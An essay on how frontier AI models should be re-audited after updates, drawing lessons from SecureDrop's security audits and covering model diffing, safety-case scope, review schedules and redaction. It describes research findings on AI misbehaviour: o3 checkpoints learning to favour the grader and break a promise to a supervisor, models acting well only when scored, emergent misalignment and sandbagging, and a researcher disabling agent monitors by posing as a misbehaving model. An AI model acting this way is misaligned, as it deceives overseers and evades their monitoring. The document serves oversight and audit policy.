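When iSEC returned to SecureDrop in 2015, it mainly examined what had changed since its previous audit. Software auditors can do this because a standard diff tool lists every changed line. Unchanged lines work as before unless they depend on something that changed, and an auditor can search for those dependencies. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes programmers reviewing the 50 lines that changed instead of a million lines from scratch.

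Subtracting one set of weights from another is easy, but the result is a list of numbers as long as the model itself and no easier to read than the weights. Further training can slightly change most of the weights at once. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) write in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* that such differences "are not generally interpretable".

The size of the difference isn't a good guide either. Developers often adjust a finished model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. One method leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. In its simplest form, the add-on changes a table of weights *W* to *W* + *ab*ᵀ, where *a* and *b* are lists of numbers. For a table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, the developer trains only 8,000 numbers to adjust 16 million. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports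 that researchers have made models misbehave across many subjects with a single add-on of this kind.

An auditor could read the new training data instead, if the developer shares it. That would catch some problems, but there may be too much data to read, and harmless-looking examples can have unexpected effects.

### What research on comparing models can show

Researchers call the comparison of two models "model diffing", after the programmers' term. Many of their methods compare activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text.

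In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained a separate network to break two models' activations into "features", patterns that often correspond to a recognizable idea. The network separates features that both models share from those that only one has. When they compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found a feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Suppressing it made Qwen willing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do.

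Jiralerspong and Bricken hadn't set up the network to look for censorship, so the method can find differences that nobody thought to test for. It found the censorship feature in all five attempts. But one comparison can produce thousands of features, of which only a few may matter, and Anthropic hadn't yet tried the method on frontier models when it described the work in March 2026. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that model diffing could have flagged the excessive flattery in an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o before release, though they didn't test this.

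Goel and colleagues tried to get models to describe their own changes. They made 4,760 fine-tuned versions of a model that each brought up a particular topic, such as basketball, only after a secret code. They used 4,660 of these to train an add-on that answers the question "What topic were you trained on?", and tested it on the other 100. For one small model, the answers averaged 4.76 out of 5 with the add-on and 1.21 without it.

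The same approach got 0 out of 100 correct when it was used to find the secret codes. The add-on was also nearly useless on a different type of change, where the models had learned about a news event. An auditor usually doesn't know what type of change to expect.

Other results suggest that the methods would work less well in an audit than in experiments. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) tested 33 models fine-tuned for a narrow purpose. An AI agent with information about the activations was over 30 times better at identifying specific details of the training than agents that could only chat with the models. However, mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the traces, and developers often train on mixed data. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) improved on earlier methods that struggled with narrow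 changes, but tested only models with at most 9 billion weights.

Auditors can also compare what the models write. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) considers methods that need only the access an ordinary customer has. With more access, an auditor could exaggerate the effects of an update to make rare problems show up sooner. A model gives each possible next word a score, and Goodfire, an AI research company, proposes replacing that score with:

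amplified score = score after + α × (score after − score before)

If α is 4, a score that the update raised from 1.0 to 1.5 becomes 3.5. A harmful reply that otherwise appears once in many thousands of samples might then appear often enough for an auditor to notice.

These tools can give an auditor good reasons to examine an update more closely, but they can't yet show that an update is harmless, because a method that finds nothing may have missed the change.

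### Later checkpoints from the same training run

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied how OpenAI's o3 changed during reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's attempts and the model learns to produce what scores well. They wanted to know whether the model was learning to do what its users and developers wanted or to do whatever the grader would reward. The two usually lead to the same behavior, because graders usually reward what the developer wants.

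To separate them, the researchers gave the model false beliefs. They wrote thousands of documents, such as invented memos and news articles, in which the grader preferred one thing and another authority preferred the opposite. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on a set with the preferences swapped. If the copies then behaved differently, each favoring what its documents said the grader preferred, the model was following the grader.

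Most of the experiments used trivial choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. The researchers took four checkpoints from one training run, made 36 fine-tuned copies of each, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, fictional EU laws. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

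The researchers then gave the model a choice with moral weight. It had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use an editing tool it needed to finish its task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended far more than the early one's on the grader's apparent preferences, but an auditor who saw only the late checkpoint's 9% might conclude that it was the more honest of the two. This is a particular problem for audits because a model may respond to an auditor's test as it would to another grader, behaving well only while the context suggests that it is being scored.

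The result is good evidence that an audit of one checkpoint may not apply to a later one, even when both come from the same run, but it has limits. The checkpoints came from a run that focused on abilities and left out safety training, so they weren't the o3 that the public used. The trend was weaker and less consistent on two of the four main sets of coding tasks, and Højmark and colleagues don't know why. The false documents might also have affected the checkpoints in other ways, although the researchers checked several alternative explanations and none adequately explained the trend.

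### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could make it misbehave on subjects unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts. The model seems to have learned from the apparent intent behind the examples as well as from the code.

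Later studies found the same effect with other data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and the model's score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* offers a partial explanation. Four unrelated kinds of bad training data acted on the same small set of patterns, which were already in the model before fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning produced broad misalignment 27.7% of the time, but the rate was 0% when the researchers blocked those patterns throughout fine-tuning.

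In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could partly predict from a model's activations before fine-tuning which questions it would later answer badly. This might eventually help auditors predict which updates are dangerous. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that measured rates of misalignment change considerably with the choice of judge and cutoff, and can partly reflect a general loss of ability, so the exact percentages deserve less trust than the overall pattern.

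A responsible developer wouldn't deliberately train a model on bad financial advice, so these experiments don't show that routine updates usually cause broad harm. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites studies in which small amounts of harmless data made models less likely to refuse harmful requests, so an auditor can't assume that a small or well-intentioned update is safe.

### One model, three updates

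The invented model M can help compare several proposals for deciding when a model needs a new audit. Suppose auditors approved M in December based on two claims. The first is the earlier claim about hacking, with a score of 22, an allowance of 10 points for better prompts and tools, and a threshold of 40. The second is that M refuses at least 95 of 100 plain requests to attack a real target.

The developer then updates M three times in a quarter. The scores below are what careful testing would show, but nobody knows them until someone runs the tests.

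| Version | Change | Exercises solved | Requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December | Audited version | 22 | 97 |
| January | New tool for running programs, with the same weights | 29 | 97 |
| February | Short fine-tuning run to make answers less wordy | 29 | 88 |
| March | Twice as much reinforcement learning on coding as in the original run | 43 | 88 |

Both claims are still true in January, because the tool uses 7 of the 10 points the developer allowed. The claim about refusals becomes false in February, and the claim about hacking in March.

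### A fingerprint of the audited version

The developer could use a cryptographic hash of M's weights as a fingerprint, like the commit hash in SecureDrop's first audit. Changing even one weight would almost certainly change the hash.

A fingerprint of the weights would flag the changes in February and March but miss the January update. The developer could also fingerprint the system prompt, tools and filters, but then correcting a typo in the prompt would set off an alarm. Either way, an alarm would show the auditor that something had changed but not whether the change mattered.

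In *Impact Is Not Invalidation*, Anand (2026) checked 10,369 claims about the behavior of 23 software libraries after updates and found that only 184 (1.8%) had become false. In a smaller sample, a tool that tracks which tests run the changed code flagged most of the false claims, but more than half of the claims it flagged were still true.

Anand also asked AI models to judge the updates. When he asked whether an update preserved the software's behavior, only about 30% of their alarms were correct. When he asked whether a particular claim still held, 71% to 97% were correct, depending on the model.

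This suggests that auditors of M should go through its claims one at a time instead of asking whether an update is "major", a label that was also unreliable in SecureDrop's version numbers. Anand's AI judges could read the changed code, but M's auditors have no readable list of changes to the weights, so they would have to rerun the tests behind each claim.

### Saying in advance which models the safety case covers

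Anthropic (2025) included a list of conditions in its pilot report that would put a later model outside the report's scope, unless the company investigated further. They include:

- The company deploys a newly fine-tuned model widely, even if only inside the company. Small "patch" runs are exempt if they use less than 5% of the previous model's fine-tuning compute and the company doesn't expect them to affect alignment.
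- A new model reasons significantly better, by an amount comparable to at least three months of progress at the early 2025 pace.
- A new model has at least five times as many reinforcement learning episodes as the last widely used model that the report covered.
- The company uses a new model in a sensitive setting where fewer than 25 technical staff can see what it is doing.
- A major government comes to rely heavily on an AI model for important decisions, or another major AI developer uses Claude at scale.

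Anthropic applied these conditions to its newer models. After a lightweight set of alignment tests, it concluded that the report covered Claude Opus 4.1. METR agreed, partly on the basis of redacted information. The report didn't cover Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, because both were better at recognizing tests and Sonnet was also more capable. Anthropic had already released both models by the time it finished the report in October 2025.

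If M's safety case had the same conditions, they would correctly require new tests in March. None of them deals directly with giving an existing model a new tool, so they probably wouldn't require tests for the January update. They also wouldn't require tests for the February run if it used 2% of the original fine-tuning compute and the developer expected no change in M's refusals. Skipping tests for that run would be a mistake, and the developer would have no reason to look for it.

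The condition on reinforcement learning also has a gap. It compares each new model with the previous one the report covered, so two successive fourfold increases would pass even though they add up to a sixteenfold increase. The condition on reasoning ability might catch this because it uses Opus 4 as a fixed reference point. A developer could close the gap by comparing every update with the version the auditors examined.

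### Thresholds for a new review

A threshold on test results tracks changes in behavior more directly than a threshold on training compute. Compute is easy to check, but the fine-tuning studies show that it poorly predicts how much behavior will change. M's developer could rerun both tests after each update and call the auditors if M solved at least 5 more exercises, or refused at least 5 fewer requests, than in December.

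Under this rule, the auditors would return after all three updates. In January they would find both claims still true. That audit would have some value because most of the allowance for better tools has been used up, but it could delay a useful feature.

The rule would also produce false alarms. If the developer used a new random set of 100 exercises each time, an unchanged model would appear to improve by 5 points or more about one time in five. Reusing the same exercises would make the comparison steadier, but they might end up in M's training data.

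Anthropic chose a simpler threshold around the time it released Claude Opus 4.6. It committed to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective assessments". This threshold is hard to evade while models are clearly improving, but it wouldn't cover an update like M's in February, which changed behavior without adding ability. Anthropic has since switched to publishing risk reports at regular intervals.

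### Safety cases that stay up to date

A developer can't write a safety case from scratch for every update. The pilot report took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people (Bowman, 2025, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*). M changed three times in three months.

A developer updates a "dynamic safety case" continuously. Each claim comes with the conditions it depends on and, where possible, a test that runs automatically. When a condition fails, the claim lapses until someone reviews it, while the rest of the case can stay in force. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for audit findings, combining automatic monitoring of things that change quickly with reviews after major events and occasional deeper examinations of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture.

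In January, M's new tool would automatically reopen the claim about hacking. The developer would rerun the exercises, get a result of 29, and keep the claim with a smaller margin. M would then fail the refusal test in February and the hacking test in March. Of the four approaches, this one comes closest to the right answer each time, but it still needs a fingerprint to detect changes and thresholds to decide when a claim has failed.

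It works less well for claims that a person has to judge because no automatic test can settle them, such as whether 40 is the right threshold or whether the exercises resemble real attacks. Claims about a model's goals are especially difficult, because the o3 experiments suggest that a model can learn to do what it predicts a grader will approve. Running a test after every update gives the model more chances to learn what the grader looks for, especially if the developer keeps training until the model passes. Auditors could keep some tests secret and replace them regularly.

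The developer also needs to decide in advance what happens when a claim lapses. If it runs the refusal test only after releasing the February update, customers will already be using a version that the safety case doesn't cover. The simplest remedy is to run the tests before releasing each update and keep the January version ready in case a problem appears later.

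## Should the audit come before each release or on a fixed schedule?

An audit before each release lets the developer fix problems before anyone depends on the new version, but it delays the release. A fixed schedule avoids that delay, but new versions come out between audits. Frontier developers should probably combine the two, with a short outside check before each release and a full review every few months.

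### What waiting cost SecureDrop

Freedom of the Press Foundation announced SecureDrop 0.3 nearly eight months after iSEC finished auditing it. Part of the delay came from difficult fixes, but the foundation says rebuilding the installer and the update system alone delayed the release by six months.

Newsrooms already using version 0.2.1 bore much of the risk while they waited for 0.3. Their servers automatically received security updates for Linux and Tor, but the foundation could not automatically update SecureDrop itself. Since 0.3 kept the same basic architecture, some of the weaknesses iSEC found were probably in 0.2.1 too, leaving these newsrooms exposed.

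The new update system soon proved useful for the emergency fix of April 2015, which the foundation couldn't have sent out automatically with 0.2.1. But the developers could have released the fixes for iSEC's findings first and the new installer later, after a second audit. Most of the delay came from adding a large project to a version the auditors had already examined.

In 2026 the process was much faster. Newsrooms had SecureDrop Inbox by early June, at most about fourteen weeks after X41 finished testing it. They lost little by waiting, because the old application still worked. The Freedom of the Press Foundation kept the old application available for a month after the release in case SecureDrop Inbox had serious problems.

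### Anthropic's timing rules

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the most detailed relevant timetable. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2.

Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months. Each report covers every model in public use on a set date, plus any internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. That date can be up to 30 days before publication, a rule Anthropic added in version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy so that its staff wouldn't have to work very recent changes into a report at short notice.

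A new model can also require a separate analysis between reports:

- If Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analyzed, it has to publish an analysis of that model.
- If an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has publicly analyzed, Anthropic has to publish an analysis within 30 days of reaching that conclusion.

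Anthropic writes these analyses itself, and the policy doesn't require an outside review of them.

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a full risk report only when two conditions are met. The report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research, and the public version is so heavily redacted that readers can't meaningfully judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can also request a review. Williams and Freund call the first condition "a very high bar" in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic announced only in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, so METR's earlier reviews went beyond what the policy required, unless the trust had asked for them.

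When a review is required, the reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive has already approved the report and made any decisions about the models. Anthropic says it will try to move toward finishing the review before the board considers the report.

### How far behind the reviews run

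| Anthropic's report | Date of the report | METR's review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot sabotage report, on models from summer 2025 | October 28, 2025 | October 28, 2025 |
| Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | February 10, 2026 | March 2026 |
| First risk report, section on automated research | February 2026 | May 2026 |
| Second risk report, section on misalignment | August 2026, covering models as of July 15 | October 20, 2026 |
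| Second risk report, section on automated research | August 2026, covering models as of July 15 | November 5, 2026 |

METR worked from drafts of the pilot report, so its review came out on the same day as the report. A review therefore doesn't have to lag behind the report, but these models had already been in use for months when both came out.

Jurkovic and colleagues published their review of the August report's misalignment section 97 days after the coverage date, and METR published its review of the automated research section after 113 days. METR's review took longer partly because METR also collected its own evidence. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 after July 15, so the August report did not have to cover it.

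### How much can change in the meantime

In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the time horizons of AI models were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR's tasks are mostly in software.

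If this trend continues, then over a delay of *L* months the time horizon of the best models grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/3.6).

| Delay | *L* (months) | Growth in time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 days, the time Anthropic's policy gives reviewers | 1.0 | 1.2 times |
| Three months | 3.0 | 1.8 times |
| 113 days, from the coverage date to METR's November review | 3.7 | 2.0 times |
| Eight months, roughly the delay of SecureDrop 0.3 | 8.0 | 4.7 times |

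For example, suppose the best model on the coverage date can complete half of all ten-hour tasks. The best model would complete half of all tasks of about 18 hours three months after that date, and half of all tasks of about 47 hours after eight months.

Reviews on a fixed schedule can be more out of date than the publication delay suggests. Suppose a developer reports every six months and the outside review comes out three months after each coverage date. The review's information is already three months old when it appears, and the next review is six months away. By then, the latest published review describes models from nine months ago, and time horizons have grown 5.7 times since.

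These figures measure capability, which is only part of risk. A time horizon measures how long a task a model can complete, not whether the model would try to sabotage its developer or how well the safeguards work. A developer might double the time horizon of its models and still reduce the risk by improving their safeguards. A small gain could also matter a great deal. If a certain kind of attack required a time horizon of 40 hours, going from 10 to 18 hours would make little difference, while going from 30 to 54 would make the attack possible.

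The growth also comes from newer models. A fixed checkpoint doesn't improve while auditors study it, although people may find better ways to use it. A review of July's models could therefore still be accurate in November, but by then people may be using different ones.

How much the timing of the audit matters depends on the argument in the safety case. An inability argument, like the one METR relied on in October, weakens as capabilities grow. A claim that a thief would struggle to get the model's weights out of the building depends more on the company's security, which might not change for a year.

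### Four possible schedules

A developer has the strongest reason to fix a problem before a release, when it can't launch the model until the auditors have finished. Testing at this stage is already common, and METR, for instance, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. A full review of a safety case is harder to fit in. METR spent about eleven weeks on automated research at Anthropic, and the outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case took three months. If a developer released six models a year and each needed an eleven-week review, the reviews would take 66 weeks in total. They would have to overlap, and the reviewers would be under constant pressure to finish.

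Fixed intervals make it easier for reviewers to plan their work, and nobody has to argue about whether a release is "major". They also don't depend on the company's judgment of its own models, as triggers based on capability can. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic's older policy required very expensive safeguards or even a pause when a model crossed certain thresholds, which gave the company an incentive not to say that one had. The current trigger for outside review could create a similar incentive, since calling a model "highly capable" can oblige Anthropic to bring in reviewers.

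The interval can be too short, though. Under its first policy, Anthropic had to test its models' dangerous capabilities every three months. In 2024, it disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days late, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. It said the shorter interval had led its teams to prioritize frequent tests over more thorough tests and better methods. These were Anthropic's own tests, but outside reviewers would face the same choice between frequency and thoroughness.

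The main weakness of a fixed schedule is that a developer can release a model just after the coverage date. If Anthropic had released a model on July 16, 2026, its risk reports might not have covered the model until February 2027. The rule about significantly more capable models partly closes this gap, but the analysis it calls for is Anthropic's own.

With continuous review, outsiders work inside the company and see changes as they happen, as a METR team at Anthropic now does. An earlier experiment suggests what this could achieve. According to METR, one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. The researcher posed as a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR thought current models would find this very hard, because Anthropic would have caught the attempt almost immediately if it had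 also been monitoring the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Reading a risk report probably wouldn't have revealed any of this.

But continuous access doesn't guarantee that the reviewers will reach a conclusion before any particular release. The public still needs a dated statement about specific models, and the developer needs a deadline for responding. Reviewers who work alongside a company's staff for years may also start to share the staff's assumptions.

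A mixed schedule would combine a full review of the whole safety case every six months with a short check before each release to see whether the case still applies. During the short check, which might take two weeks, the reviewers would compare the new model with the one in the last full review, rerun the tests behind any claims that the changes might have affected, and publish a brief conclusion. If an important claim no longer held, the release would wait until the developer had fixed the problem or made a new argument that the reviewers had examined.

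For six releases a year, the short checks would take 12 weeks and the full reviews 22, or 34 weeks in total. This arrangement would also suit Anthropic's recommendations for the industry, which allow a developer to write one analysis for a broad category of models. The short check would establish whether a new model belonged in that category.

Anthropic's Model 2, which only its staff were using on July 15, and the later Opus 5 show how the schedules differ.

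| Schedule | Model 2 | Opus 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before each release | No review while only staff use it | Full review before customers get it |
| Fixed intervals, as in practice | In the August report, which METR reviewed in October and November | Waits for the next report |
| Continuous | Reviewers can examine it while staff are using it | Reviewers can examine it before release, but might not have published anything |
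| Mixed | In the next full review | Short check before release, then a full review |

Under the mixed schedule, the two-week check may be too short to notice a subtle problem, such as sandbagging, and the developer will always want to hear that nothing important has changed. The check also depends on the quality of the last full review. It would work best if the same reviewers had continuous access, so they didn't have to learn about the new model from scratch in those two weeks.

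### Review before internal use

SecureDrop's developers can run a new version on test servers without putting any source at risk. But a frontier AI developer's staff can create serious risks by using a model before its release, for example to write code for the company's security systems or help train its successor. If the model is misaligned, a review before public release could come too late.

Anthropic recognizes part of this problem in its policy. Its risk reports must cover any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, and Williams and Freund welcome this coverage for that reason. But the 30-day deadline for analyzing an especially risky internal model starts when Anthropic decides that the model is risky, and staff may have been using it for weeks by then. Anthropic's August report also describes a review before internal deployment, but this isn't an outside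 review.

A developer has to use a model to test it, so requiring an outside audit before any internal use would be impractical. It would be better to hold the audit before the model is widely used inside the company, or before it starts doing research with little supervision. Anthropic has already introduced some delay at this stage. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company limited employees' use of a new model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Anthropic also plans to experiment with waiting two weeks before it uses a frontier model to train future ones. Reviewers already working inside the company could do a short check in that time.

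### Delay and competition

Developers' most common objection to waiting is that their competitors won't wait. In the introduction to its policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer stopped to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that Anthropic argued similarly in June 2026 that a pause by one company would mostly hand the lead to another.

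If competitors' time horizons keep doubling at the rate METR measured, they would grow by a factor of roughly 1.3 during a six-week delay and 1.6 during an eleven-week one. This is a serious disadvantage for a company that sells access to the best model. But the developer can keep working on its next model while a release is delayed, so its research would fall behind much less. Restricting internal use would slow its research more, which is a reason to keep that check short.

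Anthropic has since shown that a developer can choose to wait. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it was delaying a new model by six weeks to strengthen the safeguards. CyberScoop quotes him as saying that the delay could be longer if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news. This is weak evidence about the long-term cost, since investors may have taken the delay as a sign that the model was very capable. A 30-day outside review would have fitted into those six weeks.

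Amodei now argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he thinks good practices can spread through competition, for example when job candidates tell other companies that they chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice.

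The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic encourages other companies to race by racing to stay ahead, and that its safety standards are still far too low. But he agrees with Amodei that the lead over China is large enough to allow for reasonable precautions. If they are right, competition is a much better argument against a long pause by one company than against a two-week check.

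A developer worried about its competitors could also promise outside checks before release on conditions similar to those Anthropic has set for safeguards. Anthropic has promised that if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, it will at least match their overall reduction in risk, delaying its own models if necessary. The drawback is that every company might then wait for another to go first.

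Waiting for an audit can be unsafe, as it was for the newsrooms that stayed on SecureDrop 0.2.1. A new AI model might resist misuse better than the one it replaces, and a developer that finds a way around its safety filters shouldn't have to wait two weeks to close it. A sensible rule would let the developer release urgent fixes immediately and have reviewers check them soon afterwards. The Freedom of the Press Foundation did much the same in 2015, when it had iSEC review the code after the emergency fix.

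## How much of the report can be published?

SecureDrop's maintainers publish their audit reports in full, but frontier developers can't safely do the same with their safety cases. They can still publish most of the argument, mark what they have cut, and let an outside reviewer who has read everything say whether the cuts matter. Anthropic's policy already asks for roughly this, but in practice Anthropic has cut much of the evidence that reviewers found most useful.

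### What SecureDrop publishes

The Freedom of the Press Foundation normally posts the auditors' full report and its own response. After the 2026 audit of SecureDrop Inbox, it answered each of X41's findings and 21 minor recommendations, using X41's numbering. It had acted on ten of the recommendations. Another concerned the project's code history, which relies on SHA-1, an outdated way of fingerprinting files. The developers can't currently move to a replacement, and the foundation called the risk acceptable. In response to a recommendation about outdated third-party software, it said it has its own policy for when to update.

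Readers can disagree with these answers, because they have X41's explanation of each problem and can read the code. X41's report lists 26 such notes, so readers can also look up the few that the foundation's response leaves out.

This openness creates fairly little risk for SecureDrop. Attackers could already read the code, and the developers usually fix serious flaws before they publish the report. In 2026, the foundation even published two weaknesses it hadn't fixed yet, because X41 thought they would be hard to exploit.

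### The OSSEC exception

The one documented exception is a finding in iSEC's 2015 audit about OSSEC, a separate open-source program that watches SecureDrop's servers for signs of a break-in. Each server that OSSEC monitors sends encrypted messages to a central one. iSEC, by then part of NCC Group, found two serious flaws in the encryption. OSSEC encrypted every message using the same starting value, so messages that opened with the same text also looked alike when encrypted. It also had no strong way to detect forged or altered messages.

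The Freedom of the Press Foundation said SecureDrop was in little danger because a hardware firewall separates these messages from public networks. Other organizations that used OSSEC might not have had this protection. NCC Group therefore told OSSEC's maintainers privately, and the foundation redacted the finding when it published the rest of the report in July 2015.

About five months later, OSSEC's maintainers gave permission to publish the finding, although they still hadn't fixed the flaws. The foundation released the full text to warn users and perhaps attract volunteers to help repair the software.

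It was reasonable to withhold the finding at first, since publishing it could have endangered people who had nothing to do with SecureDrop. It was also only one of ten findings. But nobody seems to have set a deadline, so in effect OSSEC's maintainers decided how long their own users would go without a warning.

An AI auditor could easily face the same problem. A prompt that gets past the safety filters of a hypothetical model, M, might also work on other companies' models. Even if M's developer fixed its own filters within a day, it could still put those companies at risk by publishing the prompt.

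### Why a safety case is harder to publish

Much of a safety case is information that only the company has. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, as Anthropic explained when it announced its new terms for evaluators.

The clearest reason for secrecy is that a report may contain dangerous technical knowledge. Developers may test a model for each ability that experts consider essential to making a biological weapon, which the Frontier Model Forum calls a "bottleneck assessment". Publishing a full list of these abilities and the model's results on each could show a would-be attacker what they still needed to learn.

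Security details raise a similar problem. A list of what a company's monitoring fails to catch would be useful to a thief or a dishonest employee. It could also end up in the training data of a later model, which might then be able to avoid the monitoring.

Tests can lose their value once people know what is in them. If M's developer published its 100 hacking exercises, the solutions would probably spread online and get into training data. A later model might solve 45 of them without being any better at hacking. The error would be more dangerous with a test of honesty, because a model that recognized the test could appear safer than it was.

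Real conversations are often the best evidence of how a model behaves, but publishing them can compromise users' privacy. Removing names doesn't always prevent this, because the details of a conversation can also identify someone.

Trade secrecy is the hardest reason for withholding material to judge, because a developer benefits from it whether or not it makes anyone safer. Anthropic described its redactions from METR's November 2026 assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". These redactions could serve safety as well as Anthropic's commercial interests, because faster progress would leave less time to prepare for the risks.

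### Which reasons expire?

Once developers have patched a flaw and users have installed the patch, there is little reason to keep the flaw secret. Some reasons for redacting a safety case similarly stop applying over time.

| Material | Example from M's safety case | When the developer could publish it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfixed weakness | A prompt that gets past the filters | After every affected developer has fixed it |
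| Test content | The 100 hacking exercises | When nobody uses the test any more |
| Facts about an unreleased model | The score of M's successor | When the successor comes out |
| Trade secrets | How the developer trained M | When competitors know them anyway, which could take years |
| Users' data | Conversations in which M misbehaved | Only if the developer can reliably anonymize them |
| Dangerous knowledge | A working method of attacking a water company | Perhaps never |

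The same kind of material can need to stay private for longer with one model than with another. A weakness in the safeguards of gpt-oss may never be safe to publish, because OpenAI can't update the copies that people have already downloaded.

In the contract excerpts OpenAI has published, some reasons for withholding information are already temporary. An assessor must keep most information confidential for two years, and a trade secret for as long as it remains one. The outputs of an unreleased model are also confidential, but that restriction ends once the public can use the model.

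If AI time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about a hundredfold in two years. Evidence that old would then be nearly useless for judging current models, although it could still show whether the developer had been honest.

Redacted material stays secret after the reason for secrecy expires unless someone remembers the redaction and checks whether it is still necessary, as the foundation and NCC Group did with OSSEC. Anthropic's redaction rules don't require this check.

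### Anthropic's redaction rules

Anthropic's policy gives four main reasons for redacting a risk report: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and individuals' privacy. The list isn't exhaustive. Anthropic promises to disclose every redaction in the public version and aims to justify each one briefly, but warns that the justification will often be "very high-level".

When the policy requires an outside review, the reviewer sees almost everything. Anthropic can withhold material from the reviewer only to obey the law or protect its legal rights, and not merely because the material is sensitive. The reviewer then publishes answers to four questions about the redactions:

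- What kind of material did Anthropic remove, and how much?
- Does the reviewer agree with Anthropic's stated reasons?
- Do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's?
- Do any of them bear on the reviewer's disagreements with the report?

The last question is the most useful to an outsider, who can't tell whether a blacked-out paragraph hides a minor technical detail or the main evidence against a claim. The reviewer can say which it is without revealing the contents. Reviewers are not allowed to disclose confidential information, such as a model's size or cost, but they can publish anything else, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them.

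Anthropic's staff are another check, because at least 200 employees receive the unredacted final report and could notice if the public version gave a false impression. They can report concerns internally, and the policy says that any non-disparagement clause will still let them raise safety concerns in public. But they depend on the company for their jobs, and most probably have a financial interest in its success.

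The rules about redactions don't cover evidence that Anthropic never put in the report, so a developer could avoid nearly all redactions by writing a vaguer one. When METR (2026) reviewed the February risk report's section on automated research, it had no specific redactions to assess, but the section still relied partly on evidence that the public couldn't see. METR didn't review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

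The public and private versions of a report can also differ in ways that redaction marks don't show. For example, only the private version of the August report said that Anthropic's research might plausibly have sped up by more than a factor of 2. Reviewers need both versions to catch differences like this. METR (2025) received redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's pilot report, so it could compare them.

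### What reviewers have said about the cuts

In October 2026, METR commented that withheld examples had lowered its opinion of Anthropic's monitoring. This statement about redactions was useful because, without it, a careful reader would have been too confident in the monitoring. The public still doesn't know what the examples were or how serious they were.

The published November assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up left out more, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

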